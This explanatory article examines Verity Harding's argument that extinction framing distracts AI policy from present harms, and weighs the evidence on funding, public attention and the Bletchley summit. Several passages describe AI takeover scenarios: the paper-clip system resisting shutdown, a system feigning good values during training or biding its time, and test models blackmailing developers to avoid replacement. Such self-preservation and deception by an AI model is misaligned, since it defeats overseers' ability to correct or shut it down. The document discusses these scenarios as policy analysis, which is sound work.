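# Verity Harding on existential-risk framing in AI policy

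## Who is Verity Harding, and what is she objecting to?

Verity Harding (born 1984) is a British technology policy specialist. She directs the AI and Geopolitics Project at the University of Cambridge and was the first global head of policy at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory. Since 2023 she has argued, in essays, a book and interviews, that governments are wrong to treat artificial intelligence mainly as a threat to human survival. She believes fear of extinction draws attention and money away from the harm AI does to people now. She also thinks comparing AI to nuclear weapons leads politicians to see AI as a race they have to win, which leaves them fewer choices about how to govern it.

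Harding objects to the framing of AI policy debates, meaning the choice of which problem they are about. She does not claim that AI is harmless. In a 2023 interview with the University of Cambridge, *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?*, she said she wanted countries to come together against the worst abuses of the technology, such as lethal autonomous weapons.

### Government, Google, DeepMind

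Harding read history at Oxford and began her career as an adviser to Nick Clegg, then Britain's Deputy Prime Minister. She worked mainly on national security, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's profile, *Verity Harding*. In 2013 she moved to Google as head of security policy in Europe, where she dealt with online extremism and encryption, according to her University of Cambridge biography. She joined DeepMind in April 2016, a month after AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol, as she recalled in *Beware the Squirrel* (2023).

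Harding's job at DeepMind was largely to explain AI. She briefed politicians, including Barack Obama and Emmanuel Macron, on what it could do and what might go wrong with it, according to Khalili's WIRED interview, *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (2026). She also co-founded DeepMind's ethics research unit and the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and outside groups together. In 2018 and 2019 she sat on an expert network at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The network drew up the first AI principles agreed between governments, which the G20 adopted in 2019.

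All this gives her real standing on how politicians take in what technologists tell them and what they then do about it. It counts for less on whether a very capable system could escape human control, which is partly a technical question, because Harding is not a machine-learning researcher. Some of the people best placed to judge that question at her own company took the opposite view, as the events of May 2023 showed.

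It is unclear when Harding left DeepMind. Khalili dates her time there from 2016 to 2020, while the Washington Speakers Bureau's *Verity Harding*, a listing for event organisers, gives 2016 to 2021. Harding wrote in May 2023 that she had left "a couple of years ago", which fits 2021 a little better. An undated profile from Jesus College, Cambridge, *Verity Harding*, describes her as on secondment from DeepMind to the university, studying how societies governed earlier technologies. This may explain the discrepancy, since she could have given up the policy job some time before she left the company. The "decade at Alphabet" (Google's parent company) in her Cambridge biography looks like a round figure, since 2013 to 2021 is eight years.

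Both dates fall before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Harding's inside knowledge of an AI company comes from the AlphaGo period. She writes as a well-connected outsider about the chatbots that set off the 2023 debate and the race between companies that followed.

Harding founded the consultancy Formation Advisory in 2022, and through it she advises chief executives and public figures on AI strategy. It offers clients "many years of frontline experience" and guidance from people who helped to shape the technology. Someone who sells such advice does better when companies find AI useful and manageable than when they find it terrifying. This doesn't settle whether she is right, and her commercial interest doesn't explain everything she says. She told Khalili that the major laboratories are complicit in the turn from collaboration to rivalry, because talk of an arms race adds to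 their own power, a criticism that probably doesn't make her work in the industry any easier.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

People on both sides use a handful of terms loosely, and much of the quarrel turns on the differences between them.

*Existential risk* is the risk that humanity dies out, or that it survives but permanently loses its future prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow would be an example of the second kind. The best-known example of the first is a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) sets out. Bostrom's title is his word for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Suppose that engineers give such a system the goal of making paper clips:

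1. More resources mean more paper clips, so the system starts to take resources from every other use.
2. People notice and try to switch it off.
3. A machine that is off makes no paper clips. Staying on therefore serves the goal, although nobody asked for a machine that resists being turned off.
4. The system now has a reason to fight people, and it is much better at planning than they are.

In the paper-clip story, the danger comes from a machine whose engineers specified its goal badly and whose ability to pursue that goal nobody can match. The machine doesn't have to be malicious or conscious. Badly specified goals are already a familiar problem, which researchers call the alignment problem. Brookings describes a case in which developers trained a program to play a racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finish the race.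 People disagree about whether anyone will build a system as powerful as the one in the story, and how soon. Harding often encountered the story in her first years at DeepMind, and remembers the number of articles and government round tables about it as "dizzying".

*Catastrophic risk* is wider than existential risk and covers harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity survives it. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed a hundred million people, that would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would recover. Someone can find extinction far-fetched and still want governments to prepare for the virus. An argument against worrying about extinction therefore doesn't automatically apply to catastrophe, so it matters which of the two concerns Harding is criticizing at each point.

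*Present harms* are damage from AI systems already in use. For example, a bank's lending model may reject good applicants from one part of town because its makers trained it on decades of prejudiced decisions, or police may arrest the wrong man because of a face-recognition match. Harding's own recollections include Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for racist messages.

*Longtermism* is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Suppose, for illustration, that a trillion people could live in the centuries ahead. A policy that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million then saves a million lives on average, which is more than almost any policy aimed at the present can be expected to save. Both numbers are guesses, which weakens the argument. But extinction would also kill the eight billion or so people alive today. If we count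 only them, the same policy saves 8,000 lives on average, which is less than a hundredth as many but still gives readers who reject longtermism a reason to consider it.

*Effective altruism* is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its members typically compare charities by lives saved per pound, which has sent a lot of money to mosquito nets against malaria. Some members combined this approach with longtermist calculations and turned to AI, and the movement became a major funder of work on existential risk from it. Harding is open about her dislike of the movement. In *Beware the Squirrel* she called effective altruists "notorious proponents" of longtermism and said they had dominated AI safety circles until the disgrace of Sam Bankman-Fried chastened them. Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, had been among the movement's biggest donors before his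 exchange collapsed in November 2022. The groups overlap less than her criticism implies, since many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals, and many people who fear extinction from AI have nothing to do with the movement.

### March to May 2023

Alarm about AI's long-term dangers began before 2023. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and leading AI researchers warned that the technology's long-term impact would depend on "whether it can be controlled at all". Harding describes a wave of such talk that ran from 2015 to 2017 and then subsided. She had thought the worst was over, but ChatGPT brought the talk back.

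In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. One of its questions was "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" More than 30,000 people signed, according to CHAI's *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023). They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley is CHAI. The laboratories did not pause, but Russell said in September that warnings from scientists, including the letter, had made governments receptive to the message that they needed to act on safety. Also in March, TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. The essay came up in the White House press briefing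 room.

Harding published *Beware the Squirrel* on 17 May in the political newsletter Comment is Freed. She argues in the subtitle that worries about AI killing everyone are distracting people from the real problems.

The document that people now remember best, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May. In its single sentence, the signatories say that the whole world should make "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, along with other dangers to entire societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The centre, a nonprofit in San Francisco, kept it short to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts who took them seriously see how many others did too. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind throughout Harding's time there.

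Harding published her essay thirteen days before that sentence appeared, so it can't be a reply, though it is easy to read as one. She was writing about the mood of the spring, before the heads of the leading laboratories had signed a statement warning of "extinction". In May 2023 she described the people she disagreed with as "fearmongers" who had been confined to the fringe until recently. Two weeks later that description no longer fitted, since the signatories included her former chief executive and some of the most cited researchers in the field.

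The signatories asked for the risk of extinction from AI to rank with pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask governments to put it above present harms such as biased algorithms or surveillance, which they did not mention. Whether attention to extinction comes at the expense of those harms, a claim known as crowding out, depends on what happened afterwards and can't be settled from the sentence alone. But the sentence does explicitly make the comparison with nuclear war, and Harding has spent much of the time since arguing against that way of thinking.

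By October 2023 the camps in the debate over AI risk were well established. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described "deeply divided factions" behind the public declarations: people who feared far-future dangers, people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes were already doing, and people focused on business revenue or national security. Harding belongs to the second group and has argued against the other two at different times.

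### Her statements from 2023 to 2026

Her emphasis shifted over three years. In May 2023 she objected to talk of extinction. By that November, in the Cambridge interview, she was objecting to the "creeping acceptance" that AI is a national security battle which somebody must win, and she did not raise extinction directly. Most of what she has published since concerns arms-race framing, which describes AI as a contest between states, usually the United States and China, that one side must win. In an undated podcast, the BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, she argues that nuclear arms control is a counterproductive analogy for AI.

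In Harding's account, fear of AI helped to produce the arms race. When Khalili asked what had turned AI into a contest between civilisations, she named two forces. One was companies using China as an argument against regulation, and the other was a "sincerely-held belief" that the technology was dangerous, at least in the wrong hands, so democracies ought to control it. This is a more interesting charge than distraction, and more generous to the people she is criticising, since she accepts that they are sincere.

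Harding is also concerned with who gets to make decisions about AI. In September 2023, TIME put her on its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI, along with Russell and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. She told the magazine that AI was "too important just to be left to the AI community alone", a remark that Pembroke College, Oxford, quoted in *Why AI Needs You*. Russell and Hendrycks could have said much the same, since they want governments to step in.

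Her main statements on these subjects are:

- **17 May 2023:** *Beware the Squirrel*, her essay on extinction talk as a distraction.
- **12 March 2024:** *AI Needs You*, her book on what the space race, IVF and the internet can teach people about governing AI.
- **26 December 2024:** WIRED's *It's Time to Move Past AI Nationalism* (2024), her article predicting a return to diplomacy.
- **September 2025:** the paperback of *AI Needs You*, with a new preface.
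- **29 June 2026:** Harding, Turobov and colleagues' *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from her Cambridge project.
- **8 July 2026:** her WIRED interview with Khalili, on where the arms-race idea came from and where it leads.

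## Why does Harding reject extinction as a guide to AI policy?

Harding doesn't believe AI will wipe people out, and she thinks the dangers she does believe in need attention now. She argued both points in her essay *Beware the Squirrel*. Most of the essay is behind a paywall, so the account below relies on its free opening and excerpts a reader posted to the Effective Altruism Forum.

### The argument of *Beware the Squirrel*

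Harding points out that AI was "hot" long before ChatGPT. In 2017 Xi Jinping announced that China should lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Attention then shifted to cryptocurrency and the metaverse. The AI that people used every day, such as spam filters and algorithms that recommend what to watch, had become too ordinary for companies to market as AI.

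ChatGPT gave the public something to play with that seemed a little like a person. Harding draws on the scholars Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Alondra Nelson, who noted that ChatGPT feels like texting because its makers designed it to. In her view, this "human-ish voice" revived an old fear of an out-of-control system, although it is a big step from a chatbot to the end of the world.

This is a plausible account of why the fear spread in 2023, but it has no bearing on whether the fear is justified. It also fits poorly with her own history, because the paper-clip story was already filling government round tables in 2016, when DeepMind's most famous program played Go and could not talk. The first wave of alarm passed without a disaster, but that is weak evidence against the fear, since the people raising it were mostly worried about machines that nobody had built yet.

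Harding then goes "out on a limb" and says that superintelligent AI systems "are not going to cause human extinction". She asks people who spread alarm without clearly explaining how extinction could happen "in the physical world" to consider whether they are helping. She also says that there is "very little evidence, if any" for long-term AI risk and that numerous experts have refuted it. "Refuted" is too strong, because many experts rejected the idea but many others held it, as the signatures on the extinction statement showed two weeks later.

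Harding says that superintelligence won't kill everyone, rather than that it is far off or impossible. This is a bold claim because it is harder to know than either of those. But it covers only extinction, and she doesn't rule out an AI takeover that leaves people alive or a catastrophe that humanity survives.

She is explicit that AI is dangerous, now and over the next decade, and that she is personally worried about it. She fears that the "headlong rush into AI mania" will put AI to work in the wrong places, for any of three reasons:

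- **The system can't do what its makers claim.** A hospital might buy a program to read scans, for example, and find out too late that it misses tumours.
- **A person should be making the decision.** A program might predict reoffending quite accurately, and many people would still want a judge to pass sentence.
- **The use upsets the contract between a democratic government and its citizens.** Suppose that a welfare office stops someone's payments because of a score, and no official can explain the score or overrule it.

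### The 0.01% argument

Harding anticipates the objection that if there is even a 0.01% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, we should do everything we can to prevent it. "And, sure," she answers, adding that AI research is a wide field and that it's great if someone has a passion for this topic. But she argues that funders can't spend the same money on both distant risks and urgent ones.

Harding concedes more here than she seems to realize. Even without counting future generations, a 0.01% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8 billion ÷ 10,000 = 800,000 lives, roughly the population of Leeds. Governments don't normally leave a danger of that size to those who take an interest in it.

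But 800,000 is an average of two outcomes, and in neither of them do 800,000 people die. Either everyone does or nobody does. It is also the size of the danger, which is different from the good that any particular policy would do. Suppose that a government spends £1 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk:

| True chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Lives saved on average | Cost per life |
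|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 8,000 | £125,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 80 | £12.5 million |

At £125,000 a life the programme is a bargain, but at £12.5 million most hospitals could do more with the money. If the programme doesn't work, it saves nobody in either case. It could even do harm, for example by convincing governments that they had to build the most powerful systems before their rivals did. Harding later said fear of AI had done something similar.

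So the case depends on how likely extinction is and on whether anyone can make it less likely, and there is no agreed way to estimate either. AI has never driven a species extinct, so there are no past cases to count. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and thought the stakes too high for people not to find out. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

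Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, which makes the expected loss four billion lives. Harding's reply to the 0.01% case doesn't answer someone who believes this, because their argument doesn't rely on a small probability. They need to show where the 50% comes from, and if Harding thinks the chance is practically zero, she needs to justify that estimate too.

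Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a better-known version of her complaint later in 2023, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*. They compared the small-probability argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that it is rational to believe in God, however unlikely God is, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs every other concern and ends the discussion. This is a good objection to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but it fails against the calculation above, in which the loss is large but finite and a small enough probability would make the danger not worth spending money to prevent.

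Richards and colleagues also suspected that AI researchers didn't really believe in the danger, because most would refuse to stop all AI research. That was a reasonable point about people who signed statements and went back to work, but it didn't apply to everyone, since thousands of people had asked for a pause that March.

### How would it actually happen?

Harding's request for an explanation is fair. The usual answer has three steps, which Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out before looking for holes in them:

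1. Companies that build AI more capable than people will probably build systems that pursue goals. A system that can work out for itself how to reach an objective is worth more than one that needs a person to direct it.
2. Those goals will probably be terrible for people. Engineers may specify them badly, as in the paper-clip story, and nobody knows how to make sure that training instils the right ones. A system told to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well for a while, then gain enough influence to pursue revenue at society's expense.
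3. Capable systems with bad goals would take control from humans. They might do it quickly, by inventing new technology or improving themselves, or slowly, by gathering money and power faster than people can.

People who make this case in 2026 can cite more evidence than Grace could. Companies now sell agents that carry out coding projects on their own. In some laboratory tests, models have tried to blackmail developers who were about to replace them, although such tests are weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

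Grace found gaps in the first two steps. A household robot might run on thousands of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", and tidy the house reliably without looking for cleverer ways to make the world tidy. Buyers might well prefer such a robot, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

On the second step, Grace doubted that small errors in an AI's values would be fatal. Some people had argued that leaving out a single value, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. She compared learning values to learning to draw a face. A child working from memory may forget the nose, but a program trained on photographs hardly ever does, and AI might learn human values in the same way. She accepted that this argument fails if a system can recognize that it is being trained and pretend to have the values its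 makers want.

For Harding, none of this explains what would physically kill anyone. Richards and colleagues examined that question in detail and reached much the same view, though they don't mention her. They thought extinction by AI possible but extremely unlikely. They wrote that one species wipes out another by competing for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment, and that AI was doing none of these. AI depends on people to mine metals, run power stations and make chips, so a superintelligent system would presumably want to keep us alive. To do without us, it would need a fully automated economy, and people could step in at each stage of building one. Richards and colleagues called these stages "checkpoints". Autonomous weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint, and they wanted governments to stop those weapons whether or not superintelligence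 ever arrived.

Critics of the *Noema* essay replied that AI needs people only for now. A system that understood its position could behave well for years and wait. It might not have to trick anyone, because companies and armies have strong reasons to hand it more control. Checkpoints help only if people notice them and are prepared to stop. The critics also pointed out that humans drove rhinos close to extinction for their horns, without malice. These replies also apply to Harding's argument, though they were not addressed to her.

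One example in the *Noema* essay arguably undermines its argument. To show that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive, Richards and colleagues cited the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period, which changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species. The deaths were a side effect, since the plants weren't hunting or competing with most of those species, and many people fear that AI could cause deaths in the same way.

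The critics still can't describe the exact sequence of events, and they say they shouldn't have to. For example, nobody at DeepMind, Harding's old company, could have listed in advance the moves AlphaGo would use to beat Lee Sedol, but they could still have had good reason to expect a win. The comparison is limited because Go has fixed rules and AlphaGo had practised extensively, whereas an AI could not practise taking over the world.

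A government can't do much about a danger that nobody can describe. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) treats risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. Every human life is exposed, which is why the subject feels so urgent. But the hazard is just "AI", a word he finds far too imprecise for a discussion of extinction, and different routes to disaster need different laws. If the route is an engineered virus, governments can screen DNA orders. If it is the gradual handover of power stations and weapons to machines, the second item on Harding's own list of worries, they can insist that people keep certain decisions.

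### The evidence in 2026

Harding made her "very little evidence, if any" remark in the spring of 2023, and AI is now far more capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these attacks, according to the institute. It succeeded in three of ten attempts against a small, weakly defended network.

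The institute then spent five months building a harder test with the security firm SpecterOps, a network called Zero Energy with no deliberate way in. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, typically in about 15 hours and for $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier tests. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

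Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had some advantages: the testers had switched off the safeguards that public users face, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the institute said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI says a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

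This is strong evidence of dangerous capability, but not evidence that AI will cause extinction. The models were doing what the testers had asked, so their attack on a simulated company has no bearing on whether a model would turn on its makers, and breaking into a network is very far from killing everyone. The more immediate worry is that someone with bad intentions will use a model like this without its safeguards, which is a catastrophic risk even if it isn't an existential one. Harding's 2023 list doesn't really cover that risk. Its first item is AI that doesn't work as well as its makers claim, but the problem in Zero Energy is that the AI worked better than its testers expected.

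Forecasts have also changed. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed predictions about AI, revised its dates in November 2026 after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the team member who expected the fastest progress gave this only even odds of happening before 2029. The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. After such a large change in so short a time, these forecasts could change again, and the team admits that it rushed the update out and may have made modelling errors.

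These forecasts cover what AI will be able to do, not the odds that it will kill us, but they make it much harder to set superintelligence aside as a problem for later generations. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to give such systems safe goals, and they want the whole industry to pause. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the leading alignment researcher Paul Christiano has gone further and warned that AI could take over within six to twelve months. A takeover need not kill everyone, so Christiano could be right without contradicting what Harding wrote in 2023.

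Her sentence about evidence therefore holds up better today for some claims than for others. There is now plenty of evidence that AI can do dangerous things and a little that models sometimes pursue goals their makers didn't intend, but the final step to extinction still rests on argument. It probably always will, because nobody could observe human extinction and then use that evidence to make policy.

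It is unclear whether Harding would still make the same flat denial, which predates every model the institute tested. Her later work is mostly about the arms race. Others still make the case, including the science writer Philip Ball, who calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself" in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. That may be fair to some of the companies, but it is an odd description of people who are asking those companies to stop.

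## Does attention to extinction take money and attention from present harms?

In *Beware the Squirrel*, Harding expected critics to say that worrying about extinction doesn't stop anyone worrying about bias, because it isn't a zero-sum game. "Well, actually, it is," she answered, because money for research on AI safety and ethics is limited. Big technology companies may pay for ethics teams, but they spend far more on building AI and getting it into products, so outsiders need to be able to check what the companies do. Those outsiders depend on philanthropists and governments for funding. If these funders decide that long-term risk matters most, she argues, more urgent work loses support.

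In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other side's loss, which requires a fixed total. Harding shows only that the total is finite. Finite budgets can still grow, and interest in AI was growing very fast when she wrote. She may still be right that attention to extinction takes money and attention from present harms, but that claim needs evidence.

The broader charge in Harding's subtitle, distraction, could refer to at least three things: money, public attention and government agendas. Each needs its own evidence, because one can change without the others. A foundation can move its grants while the public still worries about deepfakes, and a minister can lose interest in biased algorithms while research budgets stay the same.

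### Money

Suppose that funders have 100 to spend and split it equally between research on extinction and research on present harms. Then they become alarmed about extinction:

| What the funders do | Extinction research | Present-harms research | Present harms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Move 30 to extinction | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Find 30 of new money for extinction | 80 | 50 | 38% |
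| Find 40 of new money and give 10 of it to present harms | 80 | 60 | 43% |

Extinction research ends up with 80 in all three cases, so its growth alone doesn't show whether research on present harms has lost more than half its money, kept it or gained some.

Harding leaves out the possibility in the last row. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, pointed out that alarm about one danger from AI may persuade people that AI's effects in general deserve study, so that some of the extra money goes to work on other harms. Häggström, a mathematician who openly sides mostly with the safety camp, thinks nobody can tell in advance whether the alarm will draw money and attention toward other harms or away from them.

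A smaller share of funding can hurt work on present harms even if the amount stays the same, because researchers are harder to find than money. If most of the new jobs are in extinction research, a student who might have studied biased lending may go there instead. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) list among the complaints of people who work on present harms that the extinction side has been better at recruiting students.

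Whether work on extinction takes money from present harms largely depends on what the funders would otherwise have done with it. A research council with a fixed AI budget has to take money for extinction research from something else in that budget, so Harding's argument works well there. An effective altruist donor who switches from funding mosquito nets to funding AI safety takes nothing from research on bias, because the donor was never going to pay for it.

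The available figures don't settle the matter. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, think that longtermist causes receive "outsized resources". In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they report that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research on keeping systems to their makers' goals. But they give no matching total for research on present harms, and the $336 million could belong in any of the last three rows of the table.

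There was also new money for work on AI's present harms. On 1 November 2023 ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million to work centred on AI's current effects, though they set no timetable. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, at the height of the extinction debate, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. One group's grants don't prove much, and foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so this decision may have been made before the debate peaked.

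Häggström also cites early evidence that AI ethics gained attention and resources over the rest of 2023. This is some evidence against Harding's view, but it doesn't refute it. ChatGPT had made nearly everyone more interested in AI, so work on present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction.

### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. For their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

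Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

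The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If Harding is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. They mostly didn't:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect in the first or second experiment | Effect in the third |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
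| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of these would pass the usual statistical test by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. After the correction, only the +0.18 effect is still clearly significant, and it counts against Harding's view.

The −0.42 is the one result that looks like distraction. After correction, its p-value is 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result did not recur in the larger third experiment. The paper's title is therefore a little more definite than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more cautiously that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, and Hoes told the University of Zurich's news service that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

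A more basic limit is that the results come from rating scales, on which a participant can give every danger a ten. Newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time, so attention to one danger can leave less for another. Participants also answered after a single set of headlines, whereas Harding was complaining about months of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

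Some people on the catastrophe side have claimed more. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Hoes and Gilardi and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is premature, because Harding's main argument was about funders and the study did not test the headlines on them.

Two smaller studies also suggest that the public isn't easily distracted. In an experiment by Friedrich that Häggström describes, people who first read about AI safety concerns became more willing to support action on AI ethics. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, but that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners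 who fear extinction would help their own cause by talking about present harms.

The complaint has persisted despite these findings. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" both popular discussion and policy conversations that month, and that this happens at least once a year. The experiments cast some doubt on the claim about popular discussion but have little bearing on the claim about policy.

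### Government: Bletchley Park and after

Britain is a good place to look for an effect on policy because the alarm of spring 2023 quickly reached the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. His government put £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models). The Taskforce concentrated on risks to public safety and global security. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports that Sunak said the £100 million was more than any other country had provided for AI safety. His government also held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

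In a letter to Sunak two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and experts called the event a "missed opportunity". The signatories included Amnesty International and the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. Connected by Data, a campaign group, helped organise the letter, and its policy officer set out the complaints in Cantwell-Corn (2023), *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories objected that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also wanted the government to deal with employers who fire people by algorithm, lenders who profile applicants by postcode and police who rely on discredited crime predictions. Gina Neff, who ran a technology centre at Cambridge, had said at a Royal Society event the week before that the power of a few large firms wasn't up for discussion either.

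The agenda was wider than some of this criticism implied. The chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describe four roundtables on risk:

- misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons
- sudden leaps in what models can do
- loss of human control, where participants agreed that current models "do not present an existential risk" but could not rule it out for future ones
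- effects on society, including crime, elections and inequality

Only the roundtable on loss of control was mainly about AI as an existential risk. Misuse is mainly a catastrophic risk, and the roundtable on society covered privacy, liability and fairness. But that roundtable does little to answer the open letter, because it was about frontier models. A lender's scoring program or a police force's prediction tool is usually much simpler than GPT-4. The government had already left out most of the harms in the letter when it chose frontier AI as the subject, before anyone discussed extinction.

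Officials defended themselves by saying that other forums already dealt with other parts of AI governance, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. They cited the OECD's AI principles as one example. It is unclear whether the OECD could have stopped a British employer from firing people by algorithm.

Some people who work on catastrophic risk shared the critics' concern. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh runs an AI programme at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he welcomed the agreement governments signed at the summit, but warned that a focus on frontier AI "must not detract" from work on concrete harms, many of which fall on vulnerable communities.

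At the American embassy in London, Vice President Kamala Harris described a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" In their summary of the roundtable on society, the chairs likewise called present risks "an existential threat to democracy". The extinction debate has probably changed which concerns get attention, since people who want to discuss insurance and elections have to use the word "existential".

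In the week of the summit, the Biden administration issued an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic misuse. But CSIS called the order sprawling and said it was specific about only a few subjects, including biological weapons. Loi and colleagues also point out that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The placement is good evidence that the movement had access to power, but they don't identify a law on present harms that failed because of it.

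Britain didn't rush to regulate AI after the summit, but talk of extinction isn't the obvious reason. Sunak had said beforehand that his government would "always have a presumption" in favour of encouraging innovation, which works against rules on biased lending as much as rules on superintelligence. Parliament wasn't preoccupied with extinction either. A House of Lords inquiry warned that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, though its members accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

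Sunak had promised that a new AI Safety Institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 the next UK government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

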